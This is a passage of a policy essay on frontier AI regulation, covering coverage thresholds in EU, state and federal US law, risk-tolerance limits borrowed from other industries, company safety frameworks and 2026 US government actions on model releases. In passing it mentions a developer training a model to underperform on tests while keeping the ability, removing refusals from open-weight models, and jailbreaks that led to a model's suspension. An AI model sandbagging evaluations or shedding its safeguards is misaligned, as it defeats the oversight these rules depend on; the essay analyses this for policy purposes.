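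Measured ability comes closest to what worries people. If a law aims to stop criminals from using models to break into computers, it makes sense to test how well each model can do that. Outsiders with access to the model can also repeat such a test. But they have to agree on which test to trust, which is hard when results differ as much as OpenAI's and Irregular's did for Astra. A developer that hopes to avoid regulation also has a reason to stop testing once it gets a low score.

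Bommasani and colleagues suggest that government testing bodies could help settle which evaluations are trustworthy. The thresholds in companies' own safety frameworks might also serve as a basis for agreement, preferably with outside auditors to keep the terms equal across companies.

Reach, usually measured by the number of users, is a useful criterion for harms that grow with a model's popularity. A biased model that helps thousands of employers choose whom to hire can do a lot of damage without being especially capable. The EU already gives extra scrutiny to online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the bloc.

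The number of people using a model is a poor measure of the risk of a cyberattack or biological weapon, since one determined user may be enough. It is also known only after release, too late to decide whether a first release should go ahead. If the developer has published the weights, it may not know how many people are running the model.

Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to start from their goal. Exempting small businesses makes sense if the goal is to encourage start-ups, and testing a model's abilities makes sense if it is to prevent misuse. Much of the difficulty with existing laws comes from lawmakers pursuing both goals.

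### The coverage rules

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets that condition or the developer learns that it will. The developer can argue that the model doesn't pose such a risk despite its training compute.

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the compute threshold. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it may consider, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results and reach. One marker of reach is having 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to models that the numerical thresholds miss. This gives the EU the second route that a compute threshold needs, but it works only if someone notices the model.

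California's SB 53, signed in 2025, applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who trains or starts training such a model is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties.

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in 2025, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million, as well as models distilled from them at a cost of more than $5 million. Later amendments brought the law close to California's, with the same $500 million test for large developers.

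Illinois's SB 315 is the third state law of this kind. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a June 2026 draft of a federal bill put duties on frontier developers and large frontier developers that largely mirrored the recent state laws. SB 315 therefore probably also distinguishes between these two groups.

South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves the compute threshold for its safety duties to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10^26 operations. The government can therefore change the threshold without returning to parliament.

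A failed Utah bill, HB 286, combined thresholds for compute, revenue and number of users. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill set its compute threshold at 10^26 operations and put its heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year. Those developers would also have needed a child protection plan for any chatbot with at least a million monthly users that minors might foreseeably access. The number of users is a sensible test for that requirement because the danger to children depends on how many of them talk to the chatbot.

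The most detailed American proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. It also starts at 10^26 operations, including later training, and sorts developers into three tiers:

- A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model above the line. It needs no minimum revenue.
- A large frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months.
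- A very large frontier developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the same period.

The June draft defined a large developer by revenue alone, which had to exceed $500 million in the previous calendar year, according to ArcaMax, a news syndication site. The July bill adds a spending test and lowers the revenue needed for the middle tier. As Rep. Trahan's office (2026) explains, the upper tiers also count affiliates, so a laboratory can't avoid them by moving its model into a small subsidiary. But a developer must meet both the spending and revenue thresholds to leave the lowest tier, so one that spent $20 billion and sold nothing would stay there.

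The FRONTIER Act applies only to models with a broad training set, general output and a wide range of uses. A specialised model for designing viruses could fall outside the bill however much compute its developer used.

The bill lets a Commerce Department official raise the compute and money thresholds but not lower them. This protects small developers from an official who wants more power, and it allows for ordinary models crossing the thresholds as compute gets cheaper. But the restriction is odd, because the official must consider advances in algorithmic efficiency and aim to include the models that present catastrophic risk. If developers learn to build dangerous models with 3 × 10^25 operations, the official could not lower the compute threshold to cover them, and Congress would have to amend the law.

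The European Commission can raise or lower the EU's threshold. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them. Bommasani and colleagues want lawmakers to also provide a way to replace the metric itself when it stops working.

On 19 November, Trahan outlined a revised FRONTIER Act that would leave in place state laws that are more protective. The full text had not come out ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the revision would also add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement, and that Obernolte had not signed on. Neither account mentions a change to the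 tiers, so the July figures remain the best guide.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It directs several departments to develop classified tests of AI models' advanced cyber abilities and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order uses no compute or revenue figure. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for electronic intelligence, decides which models meet the threshold after consulting other officials.

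### Three developers under the same rules

Three invented developers show how differently these rules work. Suppose all three offer their models in the EU, South Korea and the United States.

The large laboratory earned $30 billion last year, has spent $60 billion on AI development in three years, and trained its newest model with 5 × 10^26 operations. The smaller firm has earned $40 million over three years, but money from investors let it spend $2 billion on a single model, which took 2 × 10^26 operations. The open-weight developer earned $10 million and found an efficient way to train. It used 8 × 10^24 operations to build a model from scratch that matches the best models of a year ago, and anyone can download it.

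| Rule | Large laboratory | Smaller firm | Open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumed systemic risk | Presumed systemic risk | Only if the Commission designates the model |
| California's SB 53 | Heavier duties | Lighter duties | Outside the law |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Above the compute line | Above the compute line | Below the compute line |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Top tier | Lowest tier | Outside the bill |
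| Executive Order 14409 | Depends on cyber tests | Depends on cyber tests | Depends on cyber tests |

New York's law should give much the same results as California's, and Illinois's probably does too.

All the compute rules apply to the large laboratory, as their drafters mainly intended. The smaller firm is a harder case. Its model may be nearly as capable as the laboratory's, but SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act impose lighter duties on the firm because its revenue is so low. If it had earned $60 million in those three years rather than $40 million, the FRONTIER Act would put it in the middle tier, even though its model would be no more capable.

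The smaller firm arguably deserves lighter rules, because it has fewer staff to write reports and harsh rules for newcomers would leave the frontier to the companies already there. But it has $2 billion to spend on a model, so it can afford to comply, and a test based only on spending would have reflected that.

The compute rules work worst for the open-weight developer. Its model is below every compute threshold in the table, including the EU's, although its release is the hardest of the three to reverse. The EU could still designate the model based on its benchmark results. Counting business users would be difficult, because people who run the weights on their own computers don't have to register with anyone. Copies could be all over the world by the time the Commission decided.

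Supporters of the present rules could reasonably reply that last year's frontier models are no longer very dangerous to software that gets regular updates, because other developers have released models with the same abilities and defenders have had a year to use them to find and fix flaws. This is less reassuring for hospitals and small utilities that rarely update their systems, and for biology, where vulnerabilities can't be fixed with a software update.

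Last year's models also mostly ran with their developers' safeguards, which can greatly reduce the dangerous help a model gives, as they did with Astra's exploit-writing. People who download a model can remove its refusals with a little further training, so the open-weight model may give the public more dangerous help than last year's models did.

Lowering every compute threshold to 8 × 10^24 would cover this developer, but it would also include many harmless models, and the next efficient developer would fall below the new threshold. It makes more sense to keep the compute thresholds and add a power like the EU's to designate individual models, with officials testing the capable ones regardless of how much compute their training used. That requires good testers, which not every government has.

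### A public threshold or a secret one

Only the executive order could treat all three developers according to what their models can do, at least in cybersecurity, because an efficient training method wouldn't keep the White House's classified tests from detecting a model's abilities. But outsiders can't tell where the threshold is, because the order gives no number and doesn't describe the abilities that would make a model covered. The order also doesn't mention biological weapons, so it wouldn't cover a model that could help make one but was poor at hacking.

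Officials have good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. Public test questions tend to end up in training data, as OpenAI suspected with ExploitBench, so a high score may show only that the model has seen the answers. A realistic government test might also contain software flaws that nobody has fixed yet, or reveal which American systems worry the NSA most.

Keeping the exact score for designation secret also makes cheating harder. A developer that knew the score could train its model to do slightly worse on the test while keeping the ability. A developer could also avoid a public compute threshold by stopping training at 9.9 × 10^25 operations, but it would give up whatever it might have gained from more training.

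A secret threshold makes planning much harder. A start-up can quickly work out whether SB 53 applies to it by reading the law, but under the executive order a developer has to ask the government. The order provides for such conversations while a model is still in development and lets officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so those developers may learn more than the public does.

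Having the government designate models avoids a problem with an earlier AI rule in New York. Bommasani and colleagues note that companies decided for themselves whether that rule covered them, and "null compliance" was widespread. But the executive order's scheme is voluntary, so an open-weight developer that expects an unwelcome designation can choose not to submit its model.

Outsiders also can't check whether the NSA's director treats companies alike. If the NSA designated one laboratory's model and passed over a rival's with the same abilities, journalists and competitors would have no standard to compare the two decisions against. Voters couldn't argue that the threshold was too high or too low. A figure like 10^26 is crude, but anyone can read it and object to it, as many people have. A secret threshold moves part of the judgment about danger from a company to an agency, and the public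 has about as little say in it as before.

The government could get most of the benefits of both openness and secrecy by publishing the standard and keeping the test questions secret, as schools do with exams. OpenAI already describes its Critical cyber threshold in plain words without giving attackers the details of its tests. A judge or congressional committee with security clearance could then check whether officials applied the standard consistently.

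The secrecy probably does limited harm for now, because designation leads only to voluntary cooperation, such as giving the government up to 30 days of early access. The order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence. If a later law let officials delay a release based on the same secret tests, a developer would need to know the standard to contest the decision, and a court would need to know it to rule on the challenge.

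## How much risk is acceptable, and who has set the level?

Once a law covers a model, someone still has to decide how dangerous that model may be. The limit can be a capability threshold, which describes something the model can do, such as OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds. It can also be a risk threshold, which limits the harm itself and has to specify both how severe the harm is and how likely. For example, a government might accept at most a 1 in 100,000 chance per year that a model leads to an attack that kills 1,000 people.

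*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) made an early case that frontier developers should adopt risk thresholds, as other dangerous industries do. At the time, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published capability thresholds, but no developer seemed to have a clear limit on the likelihood and severity of the harm it would accept.

Their main objection to capability thresholds is that ability is only a proxy for danger, which also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, how skilled they are and how well society has prepared. A company could set its threshold for hacking at a point where the risk is ten times higher than at its threshold for biology without noticing, because the two abilities have no common unit. Measuring the risk from each in deaths or dollars would make them comparable.

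Developers mostly use capability thresholds anyway, because they can test whether a model succeeds at a task, whereas estimating risk also requires predicting what people will do with the model. Koessler and colleagues accept this and recommend that a company choose its risk thresholds first, use them to set its capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when it makes decisions.

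An example with invented figures shows how this would work. Suppose a model may add no more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 1,000 people. Suppose also that 20 groups attempt such an attack every year, each with a 1 in a million chance of success, and that the model's help would raise this to 11 in a million. The model would then add a risk of 20 × 10 in a million, or 1 in 5,000 per year, which is 20 times the limit. A model that gives this much help would therefore need safeguards that stop it from helping in at least 95% of cases, which would cut the added risk to 1 in 100,000 or less. The developer can test whether its safeguards meet that requirement.

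The developer can measure how much the model helps and how often the safeguards fail, but it has little idea how many groups are planning attacks. If there are 200 rather than 20, the same model with the same safeguards exceeds the limit tenfold. Governments have intelligence about such groups that companies mostly lack, so a developer would need a government's help even to make the estimate.

A company that sets its limit in advance also finds it harder to rationalise a release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the same order in established risk management, where an organisation chooses its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before any analysis. But a fixed limit then tempts the company to produce a low estimate of the risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about each step of a biological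 attack, from the first idea to the release of the agent, so that none of them estimates the total.

### Limits in other industries

In 2001, Britain's industrial safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), published *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. It proposes that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if the estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 per year. This limit applies to a single industrial activity, such as a pipeline or a chemical works next to a housing estate, not to the whole country.

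The figure comes from a political decision about Canvey Island, on the Thames, which had several hazardous installations close to people's homes. Parliament discussed reports on the risk, and ministers judged it just tolerable after improvements. HSE based its criterion on the level of risk that society had been prepared to tolerate there. The *Model Code for the Management of Risk Issues*, a guide for the process industries, describes the same division of labour more generally: Parliament settles the public's attitude to major hazards, taking advice from experts and consulting those who may benefit or be harmed, and HSE enforces the resulting law.

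HSE uses two limits for the risk of death to any one person. A risk above 1 in 10,000 per year is unacceptable for members of the public, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. In between, a company must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means it can refuse a safety measure only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn document for inspectors of major hazard sites, valued the prevention of one death at about £1.65m in 2008. It mentioned a suggestion that companies could be required to spend up to 10 times the value of the benefit, so a company close to the upper limit might have to spend £16.5m to prevent one expected death.

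HSE does not rely on these figures alone. In the late 1990s, the average risk of death from domestic gas in Great Britain was about 1 in 1.5 million per year, low enough to count as broadly acceptable. The regulator still took firm action, because some of the deaths happened when landlords skipped cheap safety checks and left their tenants to bear the risk. People evidently care about who imposes a risk on whom and why, as well as how large it is.

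The limits for individuals come from an account of nuclear risk that HSE wrote on the recommendation of Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), now applies the same two limits to each plant. It also sets targets that permit less harm from faults that are likely to occur more often. For anyone outside the site, the level is a radiation dose of 1 millisievert if the fault is likely more than once in 1,000 years, and 10 millisieverts if it is likely between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 years. ONR issued the 2026 edition of its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* for outside comment before making it final.

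The US Federal Aviation Administration has set a limit of one in a billion per flight hour on the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing.

These limits reflect choices more than calculations. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators had apparently copied theirs from other industries or countries, and that few had systematically compared costs and benefits. They cite a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. The acceptable frequency is 1 in a million per year under a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, but 1 in 100 billion per year under a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels. The activities differ, but probably not enough to explain a 100,000-fold difference.

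The British criterion also does not show what society would accept from AI. HSE calls its criteria guidelines rather than rigid benchmarks, and warns that this criterion may not be valid even for a burst dam. According to the withdrawn HSE guidance, inspectors did not force companies to reduce risks that were unacceptable only because of the number of people who might die at once.

The criterion still gives a sense of scale. The same guidance extends it to larger accidents by assuming that the tolerable frequency falls in proportion as the number of deaths rises. The limit is then 1 in 100,000 per year for 1,000 deaths, as in the example above, and 1 in 500,000 per year for 5,000 deaths. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of people dead or gravely injured, so a developer held to the British standard would have to show that such an event is extremely unlikely.

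### Dividing a limit between developers

American regulators used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers during a rocket launch: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which is close to the sum of the old limits. They could do this because they oversaw the whole launch, whereas nobody has comparable oversight of the risk from all frontier models.

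Suppose society decides to accept a 1 in 5,000 chance per year, from all frontier models together, of an accident that kills 50 or more people. Five developers each read that figure and keep their own risk just within it. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one such accident is

1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^5 ≈ 1/1,000

The public now bears five times the risk it agreed to, although each developer can truthfully say that it met the limit.

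Equal shares would allow each of five developers a risk of 1 in 25,000. A sixth developer would reduce everyone's share to 1 in 30,000, and a company whose model does more good might claim a larger share. No developer can work out its share alone, because the answer depends on how many others there are, how much risk they take and what division is fair. The companies could negotiate the shares among themselves, but the risk falls mostly on other people.

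This is a separate argument for collective limits, and it holds even if no developer is greedy or careless. The unilateralist's curse arises only when at least one developer misjudges its model, but here the total risk would be too high even if all five developers estimated their own risks perfectly.

HSE doesn't divide its limit among sites either, as a developer might point out. A country with 500 industrial sites, each exactly at 1 in 5,000 a year, would expect such an accident about once every ten years, and HSE's criterion would allow this. But most people live near few of those sites, if any, whereas attackers could use any of the five models against a hospital with outdated software. Its patients therefore have good reason to care about the total risk.

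The risks may also overlap. If the five models are equally capable, a criminal group needs only one of them, and the other four may add little danger. The total risk would then be between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 1,000. Each developer could also argue, correctly, that withdrawing its model alone would change little, even if withdrawing all five would remove the danger.

Koessler and colleagues warn that if developers measure their risk against what competitors are expected to release, each may behave recklessly partly because it thinks the others will. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found this kind of comparison in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks. Anthropic wrote in its policy at the time that it might lower its own requirements if another developer had already released a similarly dangerous model without equivalent safeguards,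 because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small".

### What companies and governments promised in Seoul

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Government ministers said they also intended to identify the point at which risks would be severe without safeguards.

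The companies' promise let them define a threshold by a model's abilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model. A company could therefore keep its promise without stating a probability.

Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by the time Stelling and colleagues examined them. Six others, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had committed to publishing one but had not done so. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the commitment nor published a framework.

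Governments have made less progress. In January 2026, Jackson, Raman and colleagues reported in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that there was still no authoritative, universally accepted set of thresholds of the kind the summit had called for.

Their comparison of companies' cyber thresholds shows how much this leaves to each developer. Google's threshold is reached when a model gives "sufficient uplift" in high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale, which leaves open how much uplift is sufficient. Magic, a smaller AI company, has far more specific tests. One is whether the model cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding new flaws to a tenth or less. Another is whether a talented computer science student with three months and $1m of computing would have a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledge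 the risk of cyberattacks but have not specified a threshold. The same model could therefore require extra safeguards at one company and none at another.

### How the companies' frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues work mostly at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk. They scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs this process. A framework got 0% on a criterion it didn't mention and 100% if it met the criterion to the highest possible standard, and some criteria counted for more than others. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two more checked all 780 scores for consistency.

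Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could have improved a great deal by copying their competitors.

The companies did especially badly on risk tolerance, the maximum risk that a company is willing to accept. Meta scored highest with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%, and the other nine scored below 10%. Meta led mainly because it described the outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. No company specified both the severity and the probability of harm it would accept.

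Every company except Google DeepMind scored zero for seeking outside guidance or public input on its risk tolerance. Google DeepMind got 10% for mentioning relevant research and information shared through industry forums, neither of which amounts to asking the public.

These scores call for caution. The researchers deliberately used a demanding standard from industries with decades of practice, and they assessed what companies had written rather than what they did, so a careful company with a terse document would score badly. SaferAI also helped write the framework that came third, which belongs to G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. And the study assessed Anthropic's policy as it stood before its February 2026 rewrite. But the finding about probability doesn't depend on the exact scores, because anyone can check the 12 documents for the figure.

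Companies can also change the limits they set for themselves. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI's draft framework had specific capability thresholds, but the final version, released in August 2025, did not. In July, xAI had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. Nothing outside the company prevented it from removing the thresholds because of Grok 4, though the timing doesn't prove that it did.

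### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's SB 53 gives these frameworks some legal force. Large developers must publish one, and the state can fine them up to $1m each time they violate it. The law covers "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1bn in property damage. Anthropic's draft federal bill uses the same figures.

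These figures cover only the severity of an incident, so they don't set a limit on acceptable risk. The word "material" presumably excludes far-fetched dangers, but a developer can't tell from it whether the acceptable chance of such an incident is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. HSE's criterion also starts at about 50 people, but it includes a frequency.

| Rule | Harm | Highest tolerated frequency | Who chose it |
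|---|---|---|---|
| HSE's criterion for one industrial activity | 50 or more deaths in one accident | 1 in 5,000 per year | HSE, following ministers' judgment on Canvey Island |
| UK nuclear limit | Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 per plant per year | UK safety regulators |
| US aviation limit | Failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight hour | Federal Aviation Administration |
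| SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1bn in damage | None stated | California's legislature |
| xAI's framework | More than 100 deaths, or over $1bn in damage | None stated | xAI |
| OpenAI's framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | None stated | OpenAI |

A cyberattack that killed 200 people would be a catastrophe under SB 53 and exceed xAI's threshold, but fall well short of what OpenAI calls severe harm. OpenAI has to address such an attack because California's legislature set a lower threshold than the company did.

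Lawmakers may have had a good reason to leave a probability limit out of SB 53. If they had set one at 1 in 100,000, a court would have had to decide whether a developer's model exceeded it, and expert witnesses' estimates of the risk could have differed by a factor of 1,000.

### Can anyone estimate the probability?

Koessler and colleagues consider the difficulty of estimating risk reliably the main argument against their own proposal. There are few past incidents to learn from, researchers don't understand well how AI systems work or why they fail, and estimates are least reliable for rare, enormous events. Fry (2025) goes further in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, arguing that some AI technologies are so uncertain that nobody can calculate the probability of harm.

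The nuclear industry went through a similar argument. HSE recalls that many experts thought nuclear risks were too uncertain to quantify and too difficult for most people to grasp. HSE published an account of them anyway, because it believed the public should have accurate information about important industrial risks. Nuclear engineers can at least test how often a valve sticks, but there is no comparable record of how often terrorists succeed with a chatbot's help.

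Regulators can deal with some of this uncertainty by using ranges. In the earlier example, the model's safeguards work 95% of the time. If the number of groups planning an attack could be anywhere from 5 to 200, the added risk is between 1 in 400,000 and 1 in 10,000 per year. The release would clearly meet a limit of 1 in 1,000 and clearly exceed a limit of 1 in a million. A limit of 1 in 100,000 falls inside the range, so someone has to decide whether the developer or the public gets the benefit of the doubt. Better estimates would make such cases less common, but deciding them would still require a value judgment.

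Regulators can get such ranges by asking experts about each step towards the harm separately. Jackson and colleagues propose combining the answers in a Bayesian network, a model that links uncertain quantities and recalculates the result when the evidence about any of them changes. Experts who disagree about the overall risk can then see which step they disagree about. Jackson and colleagues demonstrate the method on phishing, in which criminals trick people into handing over passwords or money. Phishing is common, so there is plenty of evidence. For an attack that has never happened, many of the inputs would be guesses, and a sophisticated calculation could make them seem more reliable than they are.

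A limit can also be set without numbers. HSE expects companies to follow established good practice whatever the estimated risk, and a regulator could forbid a release unless specific safeguards are in place. This avoids arguments about tiny probabilities, but it works best where people agree on what good practice is. Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of frontier AI, and note that most AI-specific standards predate these models.

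Koessler and colleagues conclude that, for now, risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. A developer whose estimate exceeded the threshold might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run further tests with outsiders. The regulator might also be able to veto the release. This approach seems right while estimates are so poor, because a strict numerical rule would mostly reward the company with the most optimistic experts.

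Developers face most of the same uncertainty as a legislature would, so poor risk estimates don't justify letting developers decide how much risk is acceptable.

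## What did the US government do about releases in 2026?

In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government but not to get permission for releases. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts. In June 2026, his administration stated in writing that it rejected licensing for AI models. Within four weeks, it had forced two models off the market, and the developer of a third had held back its launch at the administration's request.

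### From Mythos to the June order

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, traces the administration's change of course to Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic chose not to release that model to the general public. In May, CAISI agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, according to RTTNews' *U.S. Government Steps Up AI Oversight With New Testing Agreements*. OpenAI and Anthropic already had such agreements, which were voluntary and, as the Congressional Research Service notes, had no provision for telling the public about the tests.

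The White House may also have considered a much stricter rule. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology site, says the White House pulled a draft order in May that would have required a 90-day review before release. The site cites press reports that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted 14 days instead, and that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks lobbied Trump directly. The White House has not confirmed these reports, and the evidence is thin. If they are right, the administration was weeks away from imposing the kind of rule it then disclaimed.

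On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which made the review voluntary for models identified by the order's classified cyber tests. Developers can give the government up to 30 days of early access before any "trusted partners" get the model, and can choose those partners together with officials. The early access is partly meant to help defenders. The order also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

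In the order, Trump cited only his general powers as president. Such an order instructs federal agencies, so a developer could choose not to share its model with them without breaking the law. The Congressional Research Service warns that the scheme could miss risks if major developers decline to take part or the review is too short.

The White House order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials therefore can't use that section to create a licence, but another clause preserves the powers that departments already have under other laws, so the order doesn't promise that officials won't block releases. A third clause says that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer could hardly rely on the disclaimer in court.

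### The export controls on Mythos and Fable

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those existing powers to direct Anthropic to suspend access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including employees inside the United States. American export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner in the country as an export to that person's home country. Five Democratic senators later described the events in a letter to the administration, published in the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

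The directive concerned foreigners and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone worldwide, including American customers. Commerce and Anthropic then negotiated in private. A set of trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and Commerce lifted the controls completely on 30 June.

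Anthropic was legally required to comply, but it is unclear exactly which law Commerce relied on. The senators described it only as "an infrequently used authority" and asked the administration to explain which legal powers it intended to use for such restrictions.

The reason for the directive is also unclear. Commerce cited an undisclosed national security concern, and later descriptions attributed the directive to a narrow jailbreak. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, another private organisation had reported the jailbreak, and the government acted on verbal evidence with no report of an expert-led evaluation. Anthropic claimed that officials had tested the model with it beforehand and assured it that the model was safe. Fable returned with tighter safeguards, and more of its requests now go to weaker models.

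Officials may have had a stronger case than this suggests, since much of the account comes from Anthropic and the negotiations were private. But developers often find jailbreaks. OpenAI found some in Astra and launched the model after mitigating them. Without a published standard, outsiders can't tell whether the Fable jailbreak was any more dangerous, and other developers can't tell what kind of jailbreak would get their models suspended.

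### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 returned to its trusted partners, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and had told the government who was taking part. The Center for American Progress quotes OpenAI as saying that the government requested the limited launch. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had been planning an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

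The government's request delayed general access by at least 12 days. OpenAI described it as a request rather than an order, so the company was formally free to launch to everyone on 26 June. The voluntary framework under the June order didn't exist yet, and officials had until 1 August to design it, but they were already influencing who could use a new model and when.

### The unpublished framework

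The White House said on 3 August that the framework had been ready by the deadline but would not reveal its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. Attendees could not scan or photograph the document, so they were essentially relying on memory afterwards, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

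The tests and the threshold are classified, but the framework is not. The Next Web quotes an official saying this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". There are decent reasons to keep test questions secret, but they don't apply to a description of how the review works.

Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from anonymous sources. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk, but does not clearly define either condition. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, adds that officials from several agencies carry out the review and want a version as close to launch-ready as possible. During the review, the developer is to hold the model in a high-security environment and limit its own employees'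 access.

Those limits could make internal use safer, which is where the Hugging Face intrusion came from. But they would start late, because a model nearly ready for launch has usually been through months of testing inside the company. The framework also had no process for companies to report incidents publicly, even though OpenAI had disclosed its part in the intrusion two weeks earlier.

The framework's biggest gap is open-weight models, whose release is the hardest to reverse. It excludes them, and under its terms nothing in it should restrict them after release. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer replies that a voluntary scheme was never the right tool for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 or Qwen, because their developers have no reason to cooperate. That is true, but it doesn't explain why the framework also excludes American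 open models, whose developers might well cooperate.

Some open-weight developers don't welcome the exemption. Nolan reports a worry that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that companies outside the briefings may not volunteer for a review they know little about.

### The White House Accord

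On 29 September, after a summer of incidents and Amodei's call for a slower pace, Trump signed a one-page accord with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of it. Each company promised four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep them from breaking into other systems.
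2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". The National Law Review points out that the accord sets no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise it. It also doesn't define who counts as an independent auditor or specify what a board committee must do about a bad report, and the companies don't have to publish their audits.

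OpenAI already had internal safety reviews and a board committee to oversee them, so the main change for it would be the external auditor.

But the auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they should do. Suppose a developer designs its safeguards to block 90% of dangerous requests. An auditor could confirm that they do and give the company a clean report, even if most people would want 99%. The accord adds a check on how well companies estimate and control risk, but lets them decide how much risk to accept.

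The signers accepted that over time it might "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The National Law Review describes this as the accord's main promise. A law could require the audits and set standards for the auditors, while leaving the technical details to people who can keep up with them.

### The Super Intelligence Force

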